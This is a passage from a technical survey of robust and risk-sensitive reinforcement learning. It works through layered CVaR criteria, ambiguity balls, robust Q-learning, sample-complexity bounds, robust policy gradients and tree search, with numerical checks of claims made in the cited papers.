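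Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping the layers separate. They imagine a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the income distribution. Pooling gives the average income of the poorest 5% as the policymaker perceives it. The layered criterion, which they consider clearly fairer, computes the average for the poorest 5% under each distribution and then takes the mean over the worse half of the distributions.

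The layered value can be less cautious than the pooled CVaR. Suppose everybody loses 10 under one model, which has a prior probability of 0.1, and nobody loses anything under the other. The pooled CVaR with tail share 0.05 is 10, because the worst 5% of outcomes all come from the bad model. The layered value is only 2, because the bad model makes up a fifth of the worse half. There is also a limit on how much layering can add. Nature's factors multiply, so an outer CVaR with tail share 0.5 applied to an inner CVaR with tail share 0.2 is never above the pooled CVaR with tail share 0.1.

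Two layers also make it easy to count the same doubt twice. Suppose a planner would use a tail share of 0.3 if the chance of a loss were surely 0.1, which gives a CVaR of 3.33. Because the chance might be 0.15, the planner lowers the tail share to 0.2, and the CVaR rises to 5. A tail share of 0.3 with a chance of 0.15 gives the same CVaR, so the lower tail share already covers the doubt about the law. If the planner then also takes the worst case over the two laws, the value rises to 7.5. A single CVaR of the pooled gamble with a tail share of 0.133 would also give 7.5, so the planner cannot tell from the final value how much of the caution comes from doubt and how much from dislike of losses. To avoid double counting, the planner has to choose the inner measure as if the law were known, and then add the doubt.

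### Two risk measures at every step

Han and colleagues build a decision process around the layered criterion. The planner has a posterior distribution χ over transition laws and a value V for every state. To score an action a in state s, the planner proceeds as follows:

1. For each possible law p, apply the inner measure ρ_p to the cost-to-go c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), with s′ drawn from p.
2. Treat the result as a random number that depends on p, and apply the outer measure β to it.

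Choosing the action with the lowest score gives the Bellman equation

V(s) = minₐ β( ρ_p( c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ) ), where p has distribution χ.

If both measures are coherent, the right-hand side is a contraction, so value iteration converges. If both are CVaR, the equation takes the worst case over reweightings that multiply the posterior weight of each law by at most 1/τ_out and each next-state probability under that law by at most 1/τ_in. If the inner measure is the mean, the equation becomes the fixed-posterior equation from the section on priors. Neither equation accounts for what an action might reveal about the law.

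The solution is at least as good as any deterministic policy. Han and colleagues state that this also holds for randomised policies, but it does not. For a randomised policy, they average the inner risks over the actions before applying β, so mixing actions can hedge against the unknown model. In the three-state process, let p be 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability, and let the inner measure be the mean and the outer one CVaR with tail share 0.5. Their Bellman equation gives 2.84, the score of always taking action 1, but choosing the action by a coin toss at every visit scores 2.37.

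They also bound the error from using the posterior instead of the true law. The error is at most a constant times β applied to the L1 distance between p and the true law, at the state and action where this is largest. For an inner CVaR, the constant grows like 1/τ_in because the tail is more sensitive to the law than the mean is. In the gamble, raising the chance of a loss from 0.1 to 0.15 adds 0.5 to the mean but 2.5 to the CVaR with tail share 0.2. A risk-averse planner therefore needs a more accurate model, which is a good reason to consider risk aversion and model ambiguity together.

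### Learning in stages

The algorithm of Han and colleagues alternates between acting and planning. In each stage, the planner:

1. follows the current policy for a fixed number of steps and records the transitions;
2. updates the posterior by Bayes' rule;
3. runs value iteration from the previous stage's values until two successive guesses differ by less than a tolerance θ;
4. adopts the policy that takes the best action most of the time and a random one with a small probability.

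Value iteration must compute both risk measures for every state and action. Because the posterior is continuous, the planner approximates it with N sampled laws. It solves a small convex optimisation problem for each law to get the inner risk, then solves another to combine the N results into the outer risk. With CVaR, both problems reduce to sorting. The estimate converges to the exact value as N grows.

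If the planner can reach every state from every other and the probability of a random action stays bounded away from zero, the posterior concentrates on the true law of the training environment. As N also grows, the computed values end up within θ/(1 − γ) of the lowest risk achievable under that law. This bound applies only to the computed values, because the policy in use keeps taking random actions.

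Han and colleagues also bound the number of transitions that are enough to find a policy whose risk is within θ of the best. For small θ, the bound grows in proportion to the number of states and to

1 / ( (1 − γ)⁴ τ_in² τ_out² θ² ),

and in inverse proportion to the smallest probability with which the planner visits any state and action. With both tail shares at 0.2, the bound is 625 times as large as with both at 1. It is an upper bound, so the real price of caution may be much lower.

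The convergence result implies that the caution fades as data accumulate, as it does with the other criteria based on a prior. The outer measure therefore gives no lasting protection if the policy later runs outside the training environment. Han and colleagues suggest stopping early or choosing a larger tolerance to keep some robustness. But after an early stop, the remaining uncertainty is greatest for the states and actions with the fewest data, which are not necessarily the ones that will change.

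### Coin tosses, stock and options

The first test is a betting game. The player sees the number of heads in ten coin tosses, then either bets on whether the next ten will give more or fewer heads, or stays out. A correct bet wins 1, and a wrong bet or a tie loses 1. Each toss lands heads with probability 0.6.

With the mean as the inner measure, the best policy under the true law bets on more heads after 5 or fewer, on fewer heads after 7 or more, and stays out at 6. With CVaR and a tail share of 0.5, it stays out from 5 to 7. A simple calculation explains this. A bet that loses with probability ℓ, where ℓ is less than τ, has a CVaR of 2ℓ/τ − 1, so it is worth taking if ℓ is below τ/2. (The bet doesn't influence later tosses, and later values change little here.)

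The paper's table cannot be right for a tail share of 0.2. In the table, the player bets on more heads only at 0 or 1, and on fewer heads at 8 or above. But at 2 heads, a bet on more loses only 1.2% of the time, and at 8 heads, a bet on fewer loses 16.7% of the time. With a threshold of 10%, the player should bet on more heads at 3 or below and on fewer heads at 9 or above. It is still true that a smaller tail share generally means fewer bets.

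In the second test, a shop faces a daily demand of 0 to 10 units, with each amount equally likely. It pays 3 for each order, 1 for each unit left over and 2 for each unit of unmet demand. When the shop minimizes expected cost, it restocks to 8 units whenever it has 2 or fewer. CVaR raises this threshold to 4 for a tail share of 0.5 and to 5 for a tail share of 0.2, but the shop still restocks to 8. A robust planner with a KL ball and no inner risk aversion also restocks at 4 or fewer, but only to 7. Han and colleagues take this to illustrate how risk aversion differs from robustness. However, an inner CVaR is itself a worst case over a set of probability distributions, so the difference comes from the shapes of the two sets and need not appear in other problems.

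They then let the algorithm learn for 2,000 steps, in stages of 100, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The inner measure was the mean or CVaR with tail share 0.5, and the outer measure was the mean or CVaR with tail share 0.6. All four versions reached the best policy for the training environment faster than a learning method for nested CVaR and Q-learning, a standard method that updates its values after each transition without estimating the law. Part of this advantage comes from extra computation, since the Bayesian planner runs many rounds of value iteration per stage and the others make one update per step.

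The robustness test changed the chance of heads after training and recorded the worst result over a range of values. An outer CVaR gave lower worst-case costs than an outer mean throughout the betting game. When the chance stayed between 0.5 and 0.7, the Bayesian planners also did better than two robust methods with fixed balls, because the best policy for the training environment was still good. When it ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, all methods performed about equally. A fixed ball helps most when its radius matches the actual change, and the radii were not tuned to the changes in this test.

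The last experiment uses real prices to test hedging for a European call option, which gives its owner the right to buy the underlying index at a fixed price on a fixed date. The seller hedges by holding between 0 and 1 units of the index and adjusts the holding every month for a year. The benchmark is Black-Scholes delta hedging, the standard rule for offsetting small price changes.

| Method | Loss on CSI 300 option (RMB) | Loss on SSE 50 option (RMB) |
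|---|---|---|
| Black-Scholes delta hedging | 454.86 | 253.25 |
| Outer CVaR, inner mean | 401.23 | 189.86 |
| Outer mean, inner mean | 95.62 | 98.95 |

These results provide little evidence about layered risk measures. The inner measure is the mean in both versions, so the experiment leaves out aversion to operating risk, and the version with no risk aversion at all has the smallest losses. Those small losses don't show that it is a good hedge. The seller's monthly gain is the holding times the price change, and the holding doesn't affect the price. A planner who only looks at the mean therefore holds as much as possible when expecting the price to rise and nothing when expecting it to fall. This is a bet on the direction of the market, and one year of prices for each option cannot show whether the result came from skill or luck. A fair test of a hedge would compare how much the losses vary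 over many price paths.

### The worst CVaR of the total cost

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) uses an ambiguity set instead of a posterior and applies CVaR once, to the total discounted cost. It merges the ambiguity set and CVaR into a single risk measure for which algorithms already exist.

If nature can multiply each transition probability by at most K, and CVaR can multiply it by at most another 1/τ, the combined factor is at most K/τ. From this, Ni and Lai conclude that the worst CVaR with tail share τ is the ordinary CVaR with tail share τ/K. This is correct for one round of the standard gamble. With K = 1.5, nature raises the chance of a loss from 0.1 to 0.15, and the CVaR with tail share 0.2 is 7.5, the same as the original gamble's CVaR with tail share 0.133.

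Over several rounds the formula is wrong, because nature can use the factor K in every round, while the factor 1/τ applies only once to the whole path. The true worst CVaR is 11.1 for two rounds and 32.1 for ten, but the formula gives 10.75 and 26.4. The merged measure therefore understates a plan's risk, and by more over longer horizons. If the planner applied CVaR at every step, the factors would combine as Ni and Lai say.

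They treat a KL ball of radius K similarly, replacing the worst CVaR with the entropic value at risk (EVaR) at a tail share of τ exp(−K/τ). This fails even in one round, because the EVaR can be lower than the worst CVaR. For example, with τ = 0.2, a ball of radius 0.045 around a loss probability of 0.1 contains the distribution with loss probability 0.2, under which the gamble's CVaR is 10. The formula gives a tail share of 0.16, and the gamble's EVaR at the original loss probability of 0.1 is then about 9.2.

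A planner may trust some parts of the model more than others, so Ni and Lai also let the budget κ(s, a) vary with the state and action. They call the resulting measure NCVaR. It has the same recursion over states and tail shares y that Chow and colleagues use for static CVaR, except that each of nature's factors ξ(s′) can go up to κ(s, a)/y instead of 1/y. They prove that the operator is a contraction, compute V at 21 values of y, and interpolate between them.

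With κ = 1 everywhere, the two recursions are the same. The counterexample of Hau and colleagues therefore applies here too, and the claim that the method always finds an optimal policy is wrong. Adding a budget does not remove the cause that Godbout and Durand identified. In addition, when κ is above 1, the next tail share yξ(s′) can exceed 1, where CVaR is undefined.

Ni and Lai tested their methods on a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. A safe move costs 1, a collision costs 40, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.95. They set τ = 0.48 and K = 2, which gives a CVaR tail share of 0.24. They report an EVaR tail share of 0.03, but their formula gives 0.113 if K = 2 is exp(radius) and 0.007 if it is the radius itself. The robust values were higher and the paths changed, as expected with a smaller tail share. The new path was longer but also closer to the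 obstacles, which is odd for a more cautious plan. They never ran the plans with altered transition probabilities, so the test does not show that the plans are more robust.

### A ball around the cost

A planner can also treat the distribution of the cost-to-go, rather than the transition law, as uncertain. Coache and Jaimungal (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, do this at every step of a finite-horizon problem. A distortion risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles, like the spectral measures described earlier, but its weights need not rise with the cost, so it can also represent risk-seeking preferences. At each step, nature replaces the cost-to-go with another random cost whose quantiles differ from the original's by at most ε in root mean square. The allowed distributions form a Wasserstein ball on the real line. The approach suits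 learning from samples because the planner sees costs but does not know the transition law.

Allowing for model error with a fixed tolerance ε can leave the policy unchanged. Let w(u) be the weight on quantile u, and suppose the weights never fall as the cost rises. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the risk can rise by at most ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the root mean square of the weights. The worst case reaches this bound by raising each quantile in proportion to its weight. For CVaR with tail share 0.2, the increase is 2.24ε, whatever the original cost. Every action therefore receives the same penalty, and the robust planner chooses the same actions as one who trusts the model. Coache and Jaimungal prove this and point out that a tolerance that varies with the state would avoid it.

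Their own remedy requires nature to keep the mean and variance of the cost-to-go. Nature can then change only the shape of the distribution, and the damage depends on the action. The gamble's cost has mean 1 and standard deviation 3. Once ε is above 2.45, nature can choose a cost of 7 with probability 0.2 and a gain of 0.5 otherwise, which raises the CVaR with tail share 0.2 from 5 to 7. The gamble only ever costs 0 or 10, so a ball around the cost can contain distributions that no transition law for the system would produce.

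For large ε, the worst CVaR with this tail share is the mean plus twice the standard deviation. This causes the same problem as scoring costs by their mean and variance. If the loss of 10 has probability 0.8, the mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 4, so the score is 16. A certain cost of 10 has no variance and scores only 10, even though it is never lower than the uncertain cost. Coache and Jaimungal state that their robust measure is monotone, but this example shows that it is not when they fix the mean and variance.

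To find a policy, they use an actor-critic method, in which one part of the program (the critic) estimates how good the current policy is and another (the actor) improves it. They train four neural networks:

- One estimates the full distribution of the cost-to-go for each state and action.
- Another estimates its mean. In practice this made training more stable than computing the mean from the distribution.
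- A third estimates the robust risk. The program moves each sampled cost to the place it would have in nature's worst distribution, for which there is an explicit formula, and fits the network to the results.
- The last is the policy, which the program adjusts along the gradient of the robust risk.

Fitting a risk measure to samples requires a scoring function whose average is lowest at the measure's true value. Squared error is such a function for the mean. CVaR has no such function on its own, but there is one for value at risk and CVaR together, so the third network estimates both.

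The test problem was a portfolio of eight US stocks, with twelve decisions over six months and prices simulated from a model of past data. The risk measures were CVaR with tail shares of 0.9 and 0.8, which are only mildly risk-averse. Without robustness, the program mixed high-return stocks with low-volatility ones. As ε grew, the portfolio moved towards equal amounts of all eight stocks, and profits fell. Training took 500,000 rounds, or about 24 hours.

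An equal split is sensible when the investor doesn't know which stock will do well. But the results come from the simulated market used for training, so they show the drawback of caution and not its benefit when the real market differs from the simulation. Coache and Jaimungal prove that sufficiently accurate networks exist, but acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to find them.

### Where the doubt enters

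*Robust Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Jaimungal, Pesenti and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, puts a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of a policy's final outcome and scores the policy by the worst distribution in the ball. The score is rank-dependent expected utility, which applies a utility function to the outcomes and reweights their probabilities by rank, so a planner can seek gains and guard against large losses at the same time. This criterion is static, so the planner may later want to abandon the plan. If the utility function is linear and the weights are cautious, the ball again adds the same constant to every policy. A curved utility function avoids this. The paper derives gradients for both the planner and the opponent, and applies them to portfolio choice, benchmark tracking and statistical arbitrage.

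By contrast, Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply risk aversion only to model ambiguity. At every step, they take the expected value under each transition model and then apply a coherent distortion risk measure across the models. They do this for both the planner's objective and a separate safety cost that must stay within a budget.

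| Method | When the risk measure applies | Inner measure | Doubt about the model | What the theory provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | every step | any coherent measure | coherent outer measure over a posterior | convergence to the lowest risk under the training law |
| Ni and Lai | once, to total cost | CVaR | limits on changes to each transition law | a merged risk measure, correct for one step with a limit on probability ratios |
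| Coache and Jaimungal | every step | distortion measure | Wasserstein ball around the cost-to-go | existence of accurate networks |
| Jaimungal and colleagues | once, to the outcome | rank-dependent expected utility | Wasserstein ball around the outcome | gradient formulas |
| Queeney and Benosman | every step | mean | coherent outer measure over perturbed models | equivalence to a worst case over rectangular sets of model distributions |

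Whether the ambiguity ball is around the transition law or the cost affects what a planner can claim afterwards. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses a ball around the transition law with a risk-neutral criterion. Such a ball describes changes to the system that someone could check against data. A ball around the cost is easier to handle, but it is harder to say which real changes it covers.

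Queeney and Benosman's method requires only one training environment. To imitate other models, it stretches or shrinks the movement in every coordinate of each observed transition by a random percentage, 10% on average. It creates five such models per transition, sorts the resulting costs and gives more weight to the higher ones. Because it does this separately for each observed next state, the weight on each model can depend on where the system went. If transitions are random, this makes the method somewhat more cautious than its definition specifies.

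They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, such as robot walking, with physical parameters that differed from those in training. Standard safe reinforcement learning kept the safety cost within its limit in 51% of cases. The new method did so in 80%, and it earned 8% more reward with about half the safety cost. Replacing the outer risk measure with a plain average over the perturbed models gave 74%, so most of the improvement came from training on varied models, and aversion to ambiguity added the other six percentage points. Another method reached 82%, but it needed an opponent to interfere with the robot during training.

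## Learning robust policies from samples

Solving the robust Bellman equation requires the nominal transition probabilities for every state and action. A reinforcement learning algorithm usually has only transitions sampled from a nominal environment, such as a simulator, and must find a policy that still works when the real environment is somewhat different. To do this, it has to estimate a worst case over transition laws that it never samples.

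How hard this is depends on where the data come from:

- A simulator that can start in any state lets the learner request as many transitions as it wants for every state and action.
- A fixed dataset may contain few transitions for some states and actions, and the learner can't collect more.
- In live interaction, each transition starts where the last one ended, so the learner has to reach a state before it can learn about it.

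With a fixed dataset, the learner has to allow for both sampling error and a change of environment. For total variation, the two allowances add up. If the estimated law is within r of the nominal law, a ball of radius ρ + r around the estimate contains the whole ball of radius ρ around the nominal law. In the machine example, 100 observations gave r = 0.16 with the distribution-free formula. To allow for a further shift of ρ = 0.1, the learner needs a radius of 0.26, which raises the worst expected cost from 3.20 to 4.80. KL radii can't be added this way because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

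### Why a sampled worst case is too low

Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table Q(s, a) of the estimated cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each observed transition from s to s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ c(s, a, s′) + γ min_b Q(s′, b) ],

where η is a small step size. The bracketed target is random, but its average is exactly the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, because that side is linear in the transition probabilities. Over many updates the noise averages out.

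Jiao and Li (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the observed next state does not estimate the robust target in this way. For the gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.1, the chance of a loss can rise to 0.207 within a KL ball of radius 0.05, so the worst expected cost is 2.07. A learner with one sample would center the ball on the single observed outcome. That ball contains no other distribution, so the estimate is either 0 or 10, and its average is the nominal mean of 1, however large the radius is. With ten samples, the average estimate is 1.78, which is still below 2.07.

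The error follows from the dual formula for the KL ball. The worst expected cost is the minimum over α of α log Σ p̂ exp(w/α) + αρ, where w is the cost-to-go. This minimum is a concave function of the nominal probabilities p̂, because the logarithm of a linear function is concave and so is a minimum of concave functions. By Jensen's inequality, its average over random estimates of p̂ is at most its true value.

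The formula also helps to correct the error, because the sum inside the logarithm is an ordinary average, which samples estimate without bias. Only the logarithm and the minimum introduce bias, and it shrinks roughly as 1/n with n samples per target.

Multilevel Monte Carlo removes the bias altogether. It works as follows:

1. Draw a level k = 0, 1, 2, … at random, where level k has probability r_k.
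2. Draw 2ᵏ⁺¹ next states. Estimate the worst case from all of them, and subtract the average of the estimates from the two halves. Call the difference Δ.
3. Return an estimate from a single sample, plus Δ/r_k.

The average of Δ is the expected change in the estimate when the sample grows from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ⁺¹. Dividing by r_k compensates for how rarely the method draws level k, so the expected changes at all levels add up to the difference between the average one-sample estimate and the exact worst case. In the gamble they add up to 1.07, which brings the average from 1 to 2.07. If each level is between a quarter and a half as likely as the one before, the expected number of samples is finite. The variance is also finite if, in addition, the worst case is a smooth function of the probabilities.

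Liu and coauthors introduced this estimator to robust learning in 2022. Dam and colleagues object that it needs fresh random samples for every state and action in each iteration, which in practice requires a simulator.

### Robust Q-learning

The KL version of robust Q-learning replaces the single observed transition with a batch. For each state and action in turn, the learner

1. draws n next states from the simulator and computes their costs-to-go w₁, …, wₙ from the current table;
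2. minimises α log( (1/n) Σ exp(wᵢ/α) ) + αρ over α, which gives the target;
3. moves Q(s, a) a step towards the target and discards the batch.

Because the learner discards the data, it stores only one number per state and action, while a planner who estimates the whole transition law must store S times as many. The early guarantees for such methods were weak. The bound in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) grows with the sixth power of 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive nominal probability. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) reduced this to the third power. For p_min = 0.05, this lowers the factor from 64 million to 8,000. Jiao and Li note that both results also require a radius no larger than about p_min.

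With a Wasserstein ball the learner can update from one transition at a time. For a fixed price κ per unit of work, the dual formula gives the target

κρ + max over y of [ w(y) − κ d(s′, y) ],

where s′ is the observed next state and y is the state to which nature might move it. There is no logarithm, so the average of this target over s′ is exactly the dual objective. In the machine example with ρ = 0.2, the best price is 6. At this price nature gains nothing by moving any of the three levels, so the target is always the observed cost-to-go plus 1.2, and its average is the correct worst case of 3.40.

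The learner has to find κ from many observations, because choosing the best κ separately for each transition would give an average target of only 3.16. Neufeld and Sester published a Q-learning method for Wasserstein sets in 2024. Hafsi and colleagues describe it as limited to discounted problems, deterministic policies and tables of values.

For total variation, Jiao and Li found a simple way to reproduce the effect of the worst law using samples. That law moves probability ρ from the lowest-cost next states to the highest-cost one, so the learner replaces some observations of the lowest-cost states with the highest-cost state. In the machine example with ρ = 0.1, it would replace one in six observations of level 0 with level 2. This changes the frequencies from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the average target becomes 3.20, the correct value. The worst law depends on the values,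 which change during learning, so the algorithm works in stages and picks the replacements using the values from an earlier stage. It learns from a single trajectory and needs no simulator.

A learner can also replace the KL ball with a KL penalty, which corresponds to entropic risk. If it stores exponentials of costs, the Bellman equation becomes linear in the transition probabilities again, so a single transition gives an unbiased target. *Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) uses this to minimise long-run average costs from one trajectory, reaching an error of ε with on the order of 1/ε² samples.

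### How many samples robust learning needs

Suppose costs per period lie between 0 and 1, and the learner has a simulator that can start anywhere. Without robustness, the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best is about

SA / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and so do the other rates below. No method can do better in general. In the robust problem, ε refers to the worst-case cost, and the answer depends on the shape of the ball.

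*The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) established the rates for total variation and chi-squared balls. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) derived the current rates for KL. The table compares these rates with those for ordinary learning at γ = 0.99, a radius of 0.1 and p_min = 0.05.

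| Ball | Samples relative to ordinary learning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | (1 − γ) / max(ρ, 1 − γ) | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | between 1 + ρ/(1 − γ) and 1 + √ρ/(1 − γ) | 11 to 33 |
| Kullback-Leibler | at least ρe^ρ/(1 − γ), at most 1 + 2√ρ/p_min + √ρ/(1 − γ) | 11 to 45 |

Robust learning can therefore need a tenth as much data as ordinary learning, or more than ten times as much. The comparison between rows is rough, because a radius of 0.1 allows different changes under each distance.

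A short calculation shows why total variation makes learning easier. Let V_max and V_min be the highest and lowest worst-case costs from any state. At every step, nature can follow the nominal law with probability 1 − ρ and send the system to the costliest state with probability ρ. So V_min is at least γ[ρV_max + (1 − ρ)V_min], while V_max is at most 1 + γV_max. Subtracting one from the other gives

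V_max − V_min ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ρ)).

For γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1 this is about 9, whereas without robustness the difference can reach 100. When states have similar values, it matters less which one comes next, so the learner can tolerate larger errors in the probabilities.

In a chi-squared or KL ball, nature can make a rare outcome many times more likely. The worst case then depends heavily on transitions that seldom appear in the sample, and small errors in their frequencies change it substantially.

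The number of samples needed to learn a robust policy with a KL ball does not rise steadily with the ball's radius. When the radius is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, the robust problem needs no more data than the ordinary one, but for γ = 0.99 this means a radius below 0.0001. Once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), or 3.0 in the example, nature can make the worst possible next state certain everywhere. The criterion then depends only on which transitions are possible, and the learner can find these with about 1/p_min samples for each state and action, whatever the value of ε.

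Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds do not always match. Wang and colleagues state that they differ by at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or (1 − γ)/p_min, whichever is larger, but their table contradicts this. For γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.00001 and a radius just under 0.01, the stated maximum is a factor of 1,000, while the table gives about 10,000. The bounds are still a great improvement on the first ones for KL balls, which contained a factor of exp(1/(1 − γ)), or about 10⁴³ for γ = 0.99.

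A single trajectory gives the learner less control over what it sees. Jiao and Li prove that their method for total variation needs about

1 / ( μ_min (1 − γ)³ max(1 − γ, ρ) ε² )

transitions for small ε, where μ_min is the smallest share of time that the trajectory spends on any state and action. A second term, which does not depend on ε, covers the time the trajectory takes to settle into its long-run pattern. The bound is a factor of 1/(1 − γ) above the best possible rate. Ordinary Q-learning has the same unavoidable excess, and Jiao and Li suspect that robust Q-learning can't avoid it either. The best earlier result for a single trajectory, from 2023, grew with the ninth power of 1/μ_min, though it was for chi-squared balls.

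### States that the training environment never visits

The factor 1/μ_min hides a serious problem for live learning. Suppose a machine never breaks down in the training environment, whatever the learner does. The ambiguity set is a total variation ball of radius 0.1, so nature can cause a breakdown in the next period with probability 0.1. After a breakdown, two repairs are possible, one costing 1 and the other 10.

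No action in the training environment leads to the broken state, so a learner that interacts only with this environment cannot find out which repair has the lower cost, however much it explores. With γ = 0.9, planning the right repair gives a worst-case cost of 0.09 and planning the wrong one gives 0.90. The learner's best option is to choose each repair with equal probability, which gives a worst-case cost of 0.495. With a simulator that can start in the broken state, two trials would be enough to identify the lower-cost repair.

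Several assumptions restore the guarantees:

- **Every state and action keeps recurring.** Jiao and Li assume this of the trajectory they learn from, which makes μ_min positive. Mirza and colleagues assume that every state is reachable from every other under any stationary policy.
- **Nature can only reweight transitions that are already possible.** A KL ball in the usual order has this property, so the robust planner would ignore the breakdown. That removes the difficulty for the learner, but also the protection. Rare states remain hard to learn about. A state behind three steps of probability 0.1 each comes up once in a thousand attempts, and a KL ball of radius 0.05 lets nature make it almost nine times as likely.
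- **The learner already knows the cost of the worst state.** In a total variation ball, nature sends all the probability it moves to the costliest state. If that state ends the run at a known cost, such as the price of a new machine, the learner has nothing to find out there.

The last assumption is realistic for many kinds of accident, but not when good decisions after the accident can limit the damage.

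### Robust policy gradients

Q-learning finds a policy by scoring actions. A policy gradient method instead changes the parameters of a policy directly, in the direction that lowers its cost fastest. When the transition law is known, the gradient of the expected cost is the average along a trajectory of

Σ Q(s_t, a_t) ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

where Q is the expected cost-to-go under the current policy π. The update makes actions with a high cost-to-go less likely.

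In a robust problem, the learner can find the worst law for the current policy, hold it fixed, and compute the ordinary gradient. This works where only one law is worst, even though the worst law can change with the policy, because the worst-case cost is the maximum of the costs under the individual laws, and its gradient there equals the gradient of the cost under that one law.

This fails where several laws give the same worst-case cost, and robust policies are often found at such points. In the three-state process with p between 0.4 and 0.8, suppose the policy takes action 1 with probability x. Its worst-case cost is the larger of 4.74(0.4 + 0.2x), for p = 0.4, and 4.74(0.8 − 0.6x), for p = 0.8. This is lowest at x = 0.5, where the two are equal. From there, a learner that holds p = 0.8 fixed will raise x, and one that holds p = 0.4 fixed will lower it, but either change increases the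 worst-case cost. With a constant step size, the learner keeps moving back and forth around the best policy.

Earlier work dealt with this in simple settings. A 2023 method alternates between finding an approximately worst law and taking an ordinary gradient step. It provably reaches the best policy in discounted problems small enough for a table. In 2026, Hafsi and colleagues extended the theory to Wasserstein balls over a finite horizon. They show that when the parameters move in a given direction, the worst-case cost changes at the steepest rate among the laws that are currently worst.

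For finite problems with a known nominal law, they turn this into an exact method:

1. Compute the worst-case cost-to-go of the current policy by dynamic programming.
2. Collect all laws that come within a tolerance ζ of the worst at every state and action.
3. Solve a linear program for the direction that lowers the cost under all of these laws as fast as possible.
4. If the rate is above ζ, take a step in that direction. Otherwise reduce ζ.

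The worst-case cost never rises, and reaching a tolerance of ζ takes a number of steps at most proportional to 1/ζ². The method approaches policies that no small change can improve to first order, but these may not be the best policies. The linear program can also become very large, because the laws in step 2 combine separate choices at every state and action.

For larger problems, Hafsi and colleagues use an actor-critic method with sampled transitions. One network estimates the worst-case cost-to-go and a second estimates its gradient. For each sampled state and action, the method draws next states from the nominal distribution, finds the best value of κ for them, and computes where the worst-case distribution would move each one. It then evaluates the second network at these new positions. The second network needs one output for every policy parameter, which takes a lot of computation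 for large policies. Hafsi and colleagues don't prove that this version converges. It also underestimates the worst-case cost on average, because it chooses κ from the same samples it uses for the estimate.

They tested the approach on the coin-toss betting game from the previous section, but with a fair nominal coin.

| Radius | Bets on more heads at | Stays out at | Bets on fewer heads at |
|---|---|---|---|
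| 0 | 0–4 | 5 | 6–10 |
| 0.5 | 0–2 | 3–7 | 8–10 |
| 1 | 0–1 | 2–8 | 9–10 |
| 2 | never | 0–10 | never |

Exact robust dynamic programming gives the same policies. For example, after 3 heads, a bet on more heads wins with probability 0.83 and gains 0.66 on average. With a radius of 0.5, nature can turn wins into ties, which count as losses, by moving probability 0.21 from 4 heads to 3 and 0.15 from 5 heads to 3. The bet then loses 0.05 on average, so the player does not bet. In simulations with biased coins, the more robust policies earned less when the coin was close to the nominal one, but their profit varied less with the bias.

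### Robust tree search

Tree search plans only for the current state. The program simulates many possible futures from that state, stores the states it reaches in a tree, and mostly simulates actions that look promising or that it has seldom tried. Dam and colleagues make this robust by changing how the program passes costs back up the tree. At every node, they put an ambiguity ball around the observed frequencies of the next states and use the worst expected cost within it. They prove that the error at the root shrinks like 1/√n with n simulations, as in ordinary tree search, but the proof does not show how the constant depends on the numbers of states and actions or on the depth of the tree.

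The tests provide weaker evidence for the benefits of robustness than their results suggest. On the slippery grid of Frozen Lake, the robust planners with chi-squared and Wasserstein balls did far better than the ordinary planner even when the model was exactly right. With a slip probability of 0.3 in both planning and execution, the success rate was 35% with the chi-squared ball and 32% with the Wasserstein ball, against 10% for the ordinary planner. No planner can beat the best plan for a correct model, so the ordinary planner had failed to find that plan, and at least part of its disadvantage was unrelated to model error.

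A second test has the same weakness. A gambler tries to reach a target sum. The ordinary planner, given a model in which each bet wins with probability 0.5 or more, tends to stake everything at once, and does badly if the true probability is lower. But staking everything is a poor plan even under a favourable model. With a winning probability of 0.6 and half of the target in hand, it succeeds 60% of the time, whereas staking a quarter of the target each time succeeds 69%. The robust planners made smaller bets, which would have been better even if the favourable model were correct.

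In the third test, the planner decides when to exercise a stock option. The ordinary planner's return fell from about 5 to nearly 0 when price rises became more common than it had assumed, while the robust planners' returns stayed roughly constant.

### Successor features

Other methods are meant to adapt to a new environment rather than guard against it. Successor features, which come from work on transferring skills between tasks, describe a policy by the expected discounted totals of features such as steps or collisions. If the cost is a weighted sum of these features, the learner can evaluate an old policy under a new cost by changing only the weights.

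*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of weights for the transition law. It assumes that every law is a weighted sum of the same known transition features. For a new environment, the program looks up the weights, evaluates a library of known policies and takes the best of their actions.

They trained it on a 3-by-4 grid with four combinations of step cost and slipperiness, and tested it on several hundred others. It chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method that adapts only to changes in cost. A version trained only on changes in slipperiness reached 91.3%.

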